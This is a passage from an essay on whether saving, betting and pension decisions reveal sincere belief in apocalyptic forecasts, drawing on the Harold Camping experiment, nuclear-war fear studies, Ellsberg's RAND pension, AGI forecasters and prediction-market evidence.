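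Some doubts remain because the stakes were smaller than refusing $500 suggests. An ordinary participant who circled everything above $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted, so one who only pretended to believe would lose about $74. For some participants, the choice counted only if a coin landed heads four times in a row, which makes the expected loss less than $5. For the others, a single toss decided it, and the expected loss was about $37. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan would have cost a disbeliever more, but he got publicity for it, unlike the followers. The researchers wanted to offer larger sums, but the ethics rules for such experiments prevented it.

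The researchers also could not assure followers that God wouldn't see their choices. A follower with real doubts, having just left Camping's class, might have felt that circling a payment due after Judgement Day was itself an act of unbelief. If salvation depended on complete faith, giving up $37 would have seemed a small price to avoid that.

Another difficulty, which also affected Yudkowsky's bet, is that even a follower who was 99% sure the world would end should have taken the later money, unless she planned to have almost nothing left by 21 May. If she had $100 in the bank, she could spend $5 of it that day and still choose the $500. She would lose nothing if the world ended and be $495 better off if it didn't. The paper's appendix proves a version of this, showing that in its model anyone who asks for more than $5 later must be saving less than $5.

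Some followers may have fitted that description. Several told the researchers they were making decisions like those in the news reports, which described believers running down bank accounts and closing businesses. But the typical Adventist presumably had some savings too, and still wanted 40% extra for waiting four weeks. People seem to judge a small payment without considering what else they own. The 98.6% figure depends on the followers having done the same.

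The sample was also small and far from random. About half of those who approached the table declined after reading the consent form. Some people in both groups refused because the procedure looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, and they were probably among the stricter members. But anyone still attending Camping's Bible study a week before the predicted end was probably more committed than the average listener to his radio programme. The experiment shows that at least 22 people acted as the prophecy implied, but not what proportion of Camping's audience would have done so.

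### The same test on an AGI forecaster

The test worked because Camping named a day. Most AGI forecasters spread their credence over years, and the same four-week choice would reveal almost nothing about them. If the risk is constant and we leave out ordinary impatience, a sincere forecaster who has only this choice to consider should want the following sums in place of $5 today:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Smallest sum in four weeks | Smallest sum in ten years |
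|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.03 | $10 |
| 90% | $5.09 | $50 |
| 99% | $5.18 | $500 |

Bloom's professor, in the bottom row, states a credence as extreme as the followers', but over four weeks he should behave almost exactly like an Adventist. The ten-year column separates the forecasts well, though people's answers would also depend on interest rates and whether they thought the experimenter would still be around to pay.

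The Adventists resemble most AGI forecasters more closely than Camping's followers do. On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgement Day coming within their lifetimes at about 40%. Spread over forty years, that is a risk of about 0.1% in any four weeks, which should add about a cent to the $7. Their choices showed no sign of the belief, but it would have been wrong to call them insincere for that reason.

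### Choosing to believe

Augenblick and colleagues also wanted to know why anyone would hold such a belief. They model faith as something people choose, adapting Pascal's argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the reward is so great if he exists. In the model, a person starts with a probability, based on the evidence, that the world will carry on. They can keep that probability or adopt complete faith in the Rapture. Complete faith gets them into heaven if the Rapture comes, but they must act on it by saving nothing, so they will have nothing to live on if it doesn't.

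Suppose that the satisfaction from spending is the square root of the amount, that a person has $100, and that heaven is worth 5 on the same scale. Someone whose evidence makes them 60% sure that the world will carry on can expect a total satisfaction of 11.7 if they divide the money optimally between now and later. They choose to believe instead, because adopting the faith and spending everything now gives them an expected √100 + 0.4 × 5 = 12. Someone who is 70% sure stays a sceptic, because they expect 12.2 from doing so and only 11.5 from believing. Anyone less than about 63% sure that the world will carry on becomes completely certain of the Rapture, even if the evidence alone would have left them thinking that it probably wouldn't happen.

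The model therefore predicts that a group will split into complete believers and sceptics, with few people in between, and the stated beliefs of the two groups in the experiment fit that pattern. It also predicts that fewer people will believe if belief costs more. The experiment tested this by using coins to vary the chance that a follower's choice would count. On average, a follower with a 50% chance stood to lose eight times as much by believing as one with a 6% chance. Followers near the dividing line should have stopped believing at the higher cost, but answers did not differ significantly between the two odds.

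The researchers suggest that none of the 23 followers was close to changing their answer, or that people need longer to adjust to a new price. Both are possible, but somebody who simply found Camping's arithmetic convincing wouldn't have changed their answer either. The result is therefore good evidence that the followers were sincere, but weak evidence that they had chosen their belief. The case for choice rests more on the facts that the prophecy was recent, most Christian authorities rejected it, and other believers read the same verses differently.

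Whether someone chose a belief matters little for judging their sincerity, since a person who has talked themselves into a credence still holds it. It matters more for deciding whether to be impressed. AGI forecasters don't expect their belief to get them into heaven, so this model gives no reason to expect them to be certain. Believing could earn them their colleagues' admiration, but they would only need to profess the belief to get that.

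### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Camping's followers were a small group at the edge of American religion, but many more Americans expected a catastrophe in the 1980s. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that they saw at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29%. If critics are right about how sincere pessimists behave, half the country should have been living differently in 1983.

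In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod tested whether people save less when the threat of nuclear war seems greater, because they plan for a shorter future. He took a standard equation for American saving since the Second World War and added measures of the perceived threat. One of them was based on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster. He found that people saved less when the threat seemed greater. But the *Bulletin* moved the hands only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so other changes in the economy could easily have coincided with the moves. The clock also reflects the views of a few experts, which may differ from what households feared.

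The largest estimate comes from Slemrod (1990), *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, which compared nineteen rich countries in 1981–84. After allowing for other influences on saving, it found that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely.

This effect is probably too large for fear alone to explain. If 10% means ten people in every hundred, and they have average incomes, each would have to cut saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points on their own. Somebody who used to save 10% would have to start spending 31% more than they earned. If each of them halved their saving, from 10% of income to 5%, the national rate would fall by only half a point. Increased fear among everyone else could explain some of the rest, but probably not most of it. More likely,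 the fearful countries differed from the others in ways that the study didn't account for, which is hard to avoid with only nineteen countries.

If the same ratio held over time, the fall in fear that Gallup recorded, from 52% to 29%, should have raised American saving by more than nine percentage points between 1983 and 1989. Instead, American households saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the decade than in 1983. Many other things changed in those years, including share prices and interest rates, but they are unlikely to have hidden an effect that large.

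The most relevant evidence is about individuals. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that asked people about their fear of nuclear war and their saving. Those who professed more fear were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down savings. Fear also predicted changes in how much people saved and their plans for future saving. These links remained after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. They were statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but they may not have been large.

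The finding also doesn't establish that fear of catastrophe leads people to save less. Someone with money troubles may have little to save and also take a gloomy view of the world. The controls should remove some of this effect, but a survey can measure a person's outlook only roughly. Both the fear and the saving were also self-reported. Even so, the finding makes it harder to argue that a professed fear of catastrophe never affects people's finances.

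The direction of the effect fits the two-period model, which predicts only a modest cut in saving at even odds. An economist can detect a difference of that size across many survey respondents, but a critic looking at a single account would miss it. The prediction was less clear for nuclear war than for extinction, because survivors might badly need their savings or might find that their bank and currency no longer existed.

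### Two economists who declined a pension

Some people who expected nuclear war turned down a retirement plan entirely rather than saving slightly less. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation in 1958 to work on nuclear strategy for the American government. Alain Enthoven was an economist in the same department. "Neither of us joined the extremely generous retirement plan RAND offered," Ellsberg wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). They were in their late twenties, and he explained that neither thought they had a chance of collecting on it.

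They had, or thought they had, better information than the public. Secret Air Force and CIA estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, reading secret studies until late at night. He told a former adviser, who had accused him of selling out for a high salary, that he would gladly do the work without pay.

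Not joining the pension is good but imperfect evidence of sincerity. The plan was generous, so Ellsberg and Enthoven gave up something of value, and they did so privately. But many young employees fail to join a pension out of inertia, so a believer and an indifferent person can look the same. Ellsberg's stated reason distinguishes him from those employees, but he published it almost sixty years later. The memoir gives only Ellsberg's account of Enthoven's reason.

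The long hours support Ellsberg's account, though an ambitious young analyst in an exciting job might have worked them anyway. He and Enthoven skipped the part of their pay that would arrive too late and put their effort into preventing the war, instead of borrowing heavily and enjoying the time left, as Caplan asks pessimists to do. This makes sense for someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely but that work might still avert it.

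### Soares's statement

Nate Soares described a similar choice in October 2026 on Nicholas Thompson's podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Soares had not paid into his 401(k) for a decade, and he saw more than a 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. Gioino also quotes him as saying, "I do not save for retirement right now". This broader statement is more informative, because he could hardly have paid into a former employer's plan anyway.

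Soares gave his ten-year forecast as how things look "at this point", but the gap in his contributions began around 2016. If he had already thought then that humanity probably had less than ten years, he would have been wrong by now. More likely, he expected AI to kill everyone before he could retire but was less sure it would be soon. Not saving fits both views, so the decade of missed contributions is no evidence that he has held his present timeline for that long.

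His statement is also a self-report, and nobody has published his accounts. He made it while campaigning against the development of superintelligence, as co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publicly claiming to have given up on retirement helps that campaign by making the warning more vivid, whereas the followers in Alameda had nothing similar to gain from their answers. His claim therefore deserves some caution, though lying would be a foolish risk for someone whose influence depends on people trusting him.

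The more serious problem is that the case drew public attention because it was unusual. Gioino's article ran under a headline about the missing contributions. Suppose that 1,000 people share Soares's forecast and that 20 of them have stopped saving. Readers would hear about one or two of the 20 and none of the 980 who still save. The same selection affects Ellsberg's story, which people repeat because it is striking, and the story of Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity in OpenAI.

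One such case can refute the claim that nobody acts on a forecast of catastrophe, but these cases are almost no evidence of how many people do. Only the surveys and the Camping experiment here count the people who didn't act as well as those who did, and the experiment included just 23 followers.

### After the date had passed

Augenblick and colleagues had promised participants anonymity, so they couldn't contact them again after 21 May 2011. Instead, they collected 1,538 messages from an online forum about the prophecy, covering a month on either side of the date. Camping had taught that the Rapture would begin at sunset in New Zealand's time zone and follow the sunset around the world. Two hours after it should have started, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the right moment was midnight in Jerusalem. Eight other posts endorsed this within a few hours. When midnight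 passed, somebody pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place.

These people were sincere by every measure in the experiment, and they were completely wrong. Their willingness to give up $500 showed how strongly they believed Camping, but it wasn't evidence that he was right. It also didn't make them quicker to recognise that the prediction had failed. If anything, someone who has emptied a bank account has more reason than a lukewarm believer to explain the failure away, for example as an error in the time zone.

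Ellsberg learned of his mistake in 1961, from a new secret estimate that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) presents the "missile gap" as a warning to experts who believe they are in a race for a new technology. Enthoven went on to work at the Pentagon and then had a long career in health economics. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Alain C. Enthoven* lists a board seat he took in 1999, about forty years after he declined the pension. Ellsberg died in June 2023 at 92 (RAND, 2023), so he could have drawn the pension for more than 25 years.

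The fear could have been reasonable even though both men survived. In October 1962, little more than a year after the new estimate, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Forecasters who give events a 50% chance should expect half of them not to happen. This defense doesn't apply to Camping's followers, because they were certain.

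Ellsberg remained pessimistic after being wrong about the missiles. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview he gave at 87, he called it "unlikely, very unlikely" that humanity would survive nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and its other dangers. He compared the world to the *Titanic* steaming at full speed into icebergs. He said he couldn't call people crazy for giving up hope and drinking champagne, but he didn't join them. Although he expected nobody to be left to read his papers, he was having them digitised at the time. This makes sense if he was also planning for the unlikely case that he was wrong, and he described himself as acting as if there were a chance.

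Soares's forecast runs until 2036. If people are still alive then, that will count against it, but how heavily depends on what he meant by "more than 50%". His empty retirement account is equally consistent with just over 50% and with 95%. A sceptic who puts extinction by that date at 5% gives survival a 95% chance. Survival would favour the sceptic's forecast over Soares's by about two to one if Soares meant just over 50%, and by nineteen to one if he meant 95%.

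## How much weight to give behaviour against stated probabilities

What forecasters say and how much they save are both evidence of the probability they actually believe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the savings should change the estimate of an observer who has already heard the statement. Normal savings should change it only a little if the forecaster claims roughly even odds, but savings matter much more if the forecaster claims to be nearly certain.

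### What one savings account should change

Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a forecaster is sincere, and thinks that 70% of sincere forecasters with this forecast would save normally, compared with 95% of insincere ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has surveyed either group.

Out of 1,000 such forecasters, 800 are sincere, and 560 of those save normally. The other 200 are insincere, and 190 of those save normally. Of the 750 who save normally, 560 are sincere, so an observer who learns that a forecaster saves normally should lower their confidence in the forecaster's sincerity from 80% to about 75%. If the forecaster has stopped saving, the observer should raise it to 96%, because 240 of the 250 who have stopped are sincere.

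The same calculation is quicker in odds. Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if sincere / chance if insincere).

Suppose the odds that a forecaster is sincere start at 4 to 1, and that 30% of sincere forecasters stop saving, compared with 5% of insincere ones. If a forecaster stops saving, the odds rise to 4 × 30/5 = 24 to 1. If the forecaster saves normally, the odds fall only to 4 × 70/95 = 2.9 to 1, because normal saving is common in both groups.

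Critics and defenders mostly disagree about the 70% chance that a sincere forecaster would save normally. The two-period model predicts only a modest cut in saving at even odds, and Vanguard's clients barely adjusted their portfolios to match their own expectations, so 90% may be more realistic for a moderate forecaster. Seeing normal saving would then lower the observer's confidence only to 79%. A critic who thinks it should lower that confidence below 10% has to assume that fewer than 3% of sincere forecasters would save normally.

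That assumption is less far-fetched for a forecaster who claims 99%. If only 20% of sincere forecasters at 99% would save normally, normal saving lowers the observer's confidence that the forecaster is sincere from 80% to 46%. The observer might also start with less confidence, say 60%, because few experts are so sure of anything. Normal saving would then lower it to 24%.

"Insincere" covers a lot of ground here, since someone who says 99% might really believe 5% or might be exaggerating a belief of 50%. Suppose the observer considers three possibilities for Bloom's professor and then learns that he saves normally:

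| Credence the professor holds | Observer's probability before | Chance that he would save normally | Observer's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 5% | 20% | 95% | 38% |

The critic is right that the professor probably doesn't believe the probability he states. But there is still a 62% chance that he thinks humanity is at least 50% likely to go extinct within ten years. Normal saving is good evidence that he exaggerates, but much weaker evidence that he isn't worried.

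Critics may also count the same fact several times. If a forecaster has a normal pension, a normal mortgage, normal insurance, a normal college fund and no put options, and each fact has the 70/95 ratio, multiplying the five ratios lowers the observer's confidence from 80% to 46%. This multiplication is valid only if the five facts are independent among sincere forecasters, and they rarely are. One cautious spouse can explain all five, in which case they are hardly more informative together than one would be alone.

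### What belief has to do with action

The calculation treats behaviour as evidence of a separate belief, but some philosophers think the two are more closely connected. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring belief by the strength of a feeling, because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. On his view, a forecaster who wouldn't act on a forecast under any circumstances doesn't believe it, however earnestly they state it.

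Ramsey defined belief by what a person *would* do in suitable circumstances, so his view supports the critics less than it may seem to. He compared belief to arsenic, which is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. A pension with an employer's match is a poor circumstance for testing whether someone believes an AGI forecast. Ramsey also considered betting an inexact measure of belief, partly because an extra dollar matters less to richer people and partly because some people like or dislike betting itself.

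Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining credences by bets. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), they imagine a Zen monk who has lost all his desires. He can still think that rain is more likely than snow, but no bet appeals to him more than any other. If his credences were just his betting preferences, he would have no credences, which seems wrong. Eriksson and Hájek prefer to treat credence as a basic concept that helps explain choices but can't be reduced to them. Like the monk, an extinction forecaster has no reason to prefer one payment over another if both would arrive after everyone is dead.

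A defender of Ramsey could reply that the monk would bet on rain if he started wanting money again. The reply may work, but it makes the monk's credence depend on what he would choose in an imaginary situation, which no observer can learn from his bank statements.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) point out in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that offering someone a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. Whether a person accepts depends on their credence after receiving the offer. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, and an engineer at a leading AI company offers to bet against it at odds that break even at 25%. The forecaster may suspect that the engineer knows something, drop to 20% and refuse. The refusal would be sincere, but it would mislead anyone trying to learn what the forecaster believed before the offer. Saving has less of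 this problem because it doesn't involve an offer from someone betting the other way.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has written about people whose behaviour doesn't match what they say they believe. One of his examples is a woman who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. Another is a man who knows that a bridge on his route is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it. Schwitzgebel takes belief to be a collection of tendencies to say, feel, infer and do certain things. When someone has only some of these tendencies, he thinks it is often wrong to insist that the person either has the belief or doesn't.

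One case of this kind is a forecaster who argues for a short timeline and turns down a project because it would take twelve years, but leaves a standing pension payment in place. Asking what they "really" believe adds little to that description. The pension payment resembles the drive towards the bridge, since both can continue without the person thinking about them. A decision to *increase* the payment would be harder to explain that way.

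### When listeners depend on the speaker's word

A forecaster's conduct doesn't refute their argument, but it matters to listeners who can't assess the evidence about AI themselves and rely partly on the forecaster's word. Suppose such a listener would give AGI a 40% chance within ten years if they were sure that a well-informed forecaster meant what they said, and 20% if they were sure the forecaster didn't. At 80% confidence in the forecaster's sincerity, the listener's own forecast is

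0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%.

When the listener learns that the forecaster saves normally, the listener's confidence in the forecaster falls to 75% and the listener's own forecast falls to 35%. Even if that confidence fell to 46%, as in the example of someone who claims 99%, the listener's forecast would still be 29%. Doubts about one forecaster matter even less if many others have independently reached similar conclusions.

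In a 2009 paper on costly displays and religion, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people who learn from others risk being manipulated by speakers who profess things they don't believe. Learners can protect themselves by giving more weight to what he calls credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would seriously harm the speaker's interests if the stated belief were insincere. For example, someone who says a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing if they eat one.

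Emptying a pension because of an AGI forecast is a display of this kind, and so was giving up $500 in the experiment with Harold Camping's followers. Unlike these, the mushroom eater's display is evidence that the mushroom is safe as well as that he believes it is, because he has probably eaten it before and survived. Nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, so a forecaster's display can show only that the forecaster believes the forecast.

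Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, measured how strongly people react to inconsistency in a climate scientist. They had 3,646 Americans read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher advised people to use less energy and recommended one government policy. When an audience member asked about his own home, he described either a modest house with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated his credibility at 0.51 on average if his bill was low and 0.07 if it was high.

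The scale somewhat overstates the effect. One of its six items is whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and moving that item alone from its highest to its lowest value would cut the score by 0.33. Part of the gap therefore reflects only that participants noticed the energy bill. The effect on support for the policies doesn't have this problem and was much smaller. On a five-point scale, the high bill lowered support by about 0.2 points for five of the six policies. For the sixth, renewable energy, which most participants favoured anyway, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

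Credibility was also closely linked to participants' own plans. In the fitted model, 32% of those who gave the researcher the lowest possible credibility intended to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those who gave him the highest, though few people were at either extreme. If the model's curve holds in between, the average credibility scores for the high and low bills correspond to about 72% and 84%. These were stated intentions in an online survey, but Attari and colleagues also cite a study by Kraft-Todd and others, which found that people promoting solar panels to other residents were far more persuasive if they had installed panels themselves.

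These results describe how listeners react, which may differ from how much weight the conduct deserves. One household's energy use has almost no effect on the climate, so a researcher could be terrified of global warming and still heat a large house, but participants still rated him lower for it. An AGI forecaster who saves for a pension can expect the same reaction, whether or not it is fair.

The comparison with the climate researcher is inexact because he told others to do something he hadn't done, while AGI forecasters rarely tell anyone to stop saving, although Elon Musk has. The closer parallel is a forecaster who calls for a halt to AGI development while working for, or holding shares in, a company that is trying to build AGI.

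In a second experiment with 1,772 participants, researchers who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home regained their credibility with listeners after cutting back, even if they hadn't stopped altogether.

Going further than that may bring no extra benefit. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) compared advocates whose lives were unsustainable, somewhat sustainable or highly sustainable. Their credibility scores were 0.18, 0.56 and 0.57 when the advocate was a scientist, and 0.31, 0.59 and 0.56 when she was a neighbour, so people held the expert's inconsistency against her more. The highly sustainable advocates were, if anything, slightly worse than the somewhat sustainable ones at getting people interested in renewable electricity, though that difference could be due to chance.

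If the same pattern holds for money, a forecaster who has cut their voluntary saving and can explain why may be as credible as one who has spent everything, and less likely to look like a fanatic. Nobody has tested this with AGI forecasters, and legislators may react differently from online survey participants.

### Judging the stated number by the same standard

Forecasters' stated probabilities are often unclear, but critics commonly take them at face value while examining the forecasters' conduct closely. In the two-period model with a γ of 2, Soares's "more than 50%" implies saving 41% of wealth if he means 51%, but only 18% if he means 95%. If a forecaster says only that AGI is coming "soon", with no date or definition, no level of saving would be inconsistent with the claim.

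People can also have motives to state a particular number, so the same statement can deserve different weight from different people. Suppose, again for illustration, that an observer initially gives a speaker a 30% chance of believing in a short timeline. An AI executive who is raising money might announce a short timeline 90% of the time if he believed in one and 60% of the time if he didn't, so his announcement should raise the observer's probability only to 39%. A professor with no stake in the industry might announce one 80% of the time if she believed in it and 10% of the time if she didn't, so her announcement should raise the probability to 77%.

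Owning shares in AI companies gives someone a reason to predict rapid progress. If someone with $5 million in such shares made a public forecast that raised the share price by 1%, they would gain $50,000. The motive for predicting extinction is less obvious. A frightened public may demand regulation that hurts the companies, but it may also conclude that their products are very powerful.

Doing what the critics ask makes this problem worse. Someone who follows Cowen's advice and buys puts will gain if the market panics, so they have a reason to frighten people. Someone who backs a forecast of fast progress by buying Nvidia shares has a reason to encourage optimism. The purchase is evidence of what the buyer believed at the time, but it makes their later statements less trustworthy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter predicting superintelligence in 2028 is consistent with how he invests, but it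 went to people whose money he wants to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings are easier to trust in this respect, because he was prepared to lose most of his wealth to be free to make them.

Loyalty to a group can distort forecasts even when no money is involved. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, cite research by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert on professional economists. Republican-affiliated economists forecast higher growth when a Republican is president, and their forecasts are less accurate at those times. They may well have believed their forecasts, so their bias isn't a sign of insincerity.

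Cowen suspects something similar of people who worry about AI. In his Marginal Revolution post on finance fallacies, he imagined a worrier who dismisses $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs as too mundane a fear, but clings to a more dramatic one because it is "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". He admitted that he doesn't generally like psychoanalysing opponents, but justified doing so here by the number of obvious errors that very smart people make on the subject. But smart people with no view on AI also make errors about options. Sceptics have in-groups too, and people can sincerely hold beliefs they got from friends.

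A forecaster's record on other questions is a better guide to how to read their numbers. If only 60% of the things they called 90% likely have happened, their 99% should worry a listener less than a 99% from someone whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten. In a large forecasting tournament described in Scientific American, about twenty questions per person were enough for the organisers to start giving better forecasters more weight. Twenty is still a small number for judging one individual, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% twenty times will usually be right between 10 and 18 times.

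Forecasters can't build such a record on AGI itself, because it either has arrived or hasn't, but they can build one on nearer questions, such as when AI will pass a particular test. According to the same account, accurate forecasters revise their numbers often. A forecaster who never changes their AGI date is probably ignoring new evidence, though critics sometimes treat a changed date as a sign of bad faith.

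### Whether money makes forecasts better

People who demand bets assume that forecasts are more reliable when forecasters have money at stake. Economists commonly believe this, and some evidence backs it, but direct comparisons have given it surprisingly little support.

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites where people traded contracts on 208 games of American football. A contract paid 100 if a team won, so its price worked as a percentage probability. Traders on TradeSports used real money. Those on NewsFutures used play money and couldn't lose anything, although the most successful could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference easily explained by chance.

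Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money site, people can only become rich by predicting well.

Both groups in that comparison were trading. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, tested whether trades reveal more than statements do. It randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 world events, such as whether Iran would blockade the Strait of Hormuz. They had to state a probability before placing each order. They competed for prestige and didn't win or lose money on their trades.

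A simple average of the stated probabilities was less accurate than the market price. The researchers then combined the statements using a formula they had fixed in advance from earlier data. It kept only recent statements, gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. This made the statements at least as accurate as the prices. The difference was equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and could have been luck. But averaging the statements and the prices gave clearly better forecasts than the prices alone, so the statements contained information that people's trades didn't. The statements did best when the outcome was months away, and the prices did best just before it.

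Sincere people also contradicted themselves in the experiment. About 16% of the orders would have lost money on average by the trader's own stated probability, as when somebody gives an event a 45% chance and bids $65 for a contract that pays $100 if it happens. Some of these traders were probably closing a position to lock in a gain. Still, the traders were well educated, had no reason to lie and stated the probability as part of the same order. An AGI forecaster's pension may reflect decisions made years before the forecast, so we should expect some mismatch between the two.

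Other results depend on how researchers combine the stated forecasts. In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017), which covers more than 2,400 people and 261 events in the same tournament, market prices again beat the simple average of stated forecasts. According to Scientific American, the stated forecasts had errors 10% to 20% smaller than the markets once the organisers used information about skill.

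More recent work on elections is more favourable to forecasts backed by money. Crane and Strumpf studied $338 million of trading on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, in the month before the 2024 election. They measured accuracy by average squared error, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. The markets favoured Donald Trump, who won, so their better scores partly reflect one correct prediction. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives, where traders had staked less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model was more accurate than Kalshi.

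Their data on individual traders bear more directly on sincerity. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and most of Kalshi's money came from areas that voted heavily Democratic. Among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the politics of their home area was unrelated to the side they took. One-off bettors seem to have bet partly to support their candidate. A single $100 bet on AGI may likewise reflect which side the bettor supports more than the bettor's credence.

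A larger stake doesn't guarantee a better forecast, however. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the same campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, they found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, and that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. The exchanges listed different questions, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy. Crane and Strumpf found PredictIt less accurate than the others in the presidential race itself.

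Almost all of this evidence concerns events that are settled within months. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's volume. A bet on AGI in 2035 takes much longer to settle, and the Good Judgment volunteers' stated probabilities did better than their trades on distant questions.

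These studies also can't show whether money makes people more *honest*. The Good Judgment volunteers had nothing to gain by misreporting, whereas a public forecaster may have a book to sell or an employer to please. A costly bet could help keep such a forecaster honest, and so could an anonymous survey, which removes the audience. The survey would also work for people who expect money to become useless.

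### Which financial facts separate sincere from insincere forecasters

A financial fact is informative if it is much more or much less common among sincere forecasters than among insincere ones. The table ranks some examples for a forecaster who has spare savings and gives extinction a 90% chance within ten years. The observer again starts at 80%, and all the percentages are illustrative.

| What the observer learns | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Confidence afterwards |
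|---|---|---|---|
| Privately turned down a large sum because it would arrive too late | 10% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Cut voluntary saving sharply soon after raising the forecast | 40% | 4% | 98% |
| Took a large prepaid extinction bet | 4% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Bought an annuity that starts paying in thirty years | 2% | 12% | 40% |
| Left voluntary saving unchanged for years | 40% | 95% | 63% |
| Took a public $100 bet | 15% | 10% | 86% |
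| Owns no put options | 90% | 98% | 79% |
| Contributes to a pension up to the employer's match | 85% | 90% | 79% |
| Refused a prepaid extinction bet | 97% | 99% | 80% |

The refused payment deserves the highest likelihood ratio because it was private and costly, so an insincere person would have lost a lot of money and impressed nobody. Daniel Ellsberg's decision not to join RAND's pension plan deserves a slightly lower ratio because inertia could also explain it.

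The cut in saving ranks almost as high because of its timing. Many people save little, but few have an unrelated reason to start saving less just after they raise their probability of AGI. Greg Colbourn's €10,000 bet ranks slightly lower because he also wanted the publicity. The annuity is the best evidence against sincerity because inertia can't explain it.

Critics most often mention the facts at the bottom of the table. Most people would do the same whatever they expected from AI, so learning any of these facts about a forecaster changes very little. The strongest point critics commonly make is the unchanged saving in the middle of the table, which is stronger evidence when the forecast is higher. An observer who started at even odds would become 63% confident that the forecaster was insincere if the forecast was 40%, and 79% confident if it was 90%.

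The order is different for someone who expects AGI soon but doesn't expect extinction, because refusing a bet is then more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth by 2033 a 90% chance but refuses a secure, affordable bet on it that breaks even at 20%. If 30% of sincere forecasters and 85% of insincere ones would refuse, an observer who was 80% confident that the forecaster was sincere should now be 59% confident.
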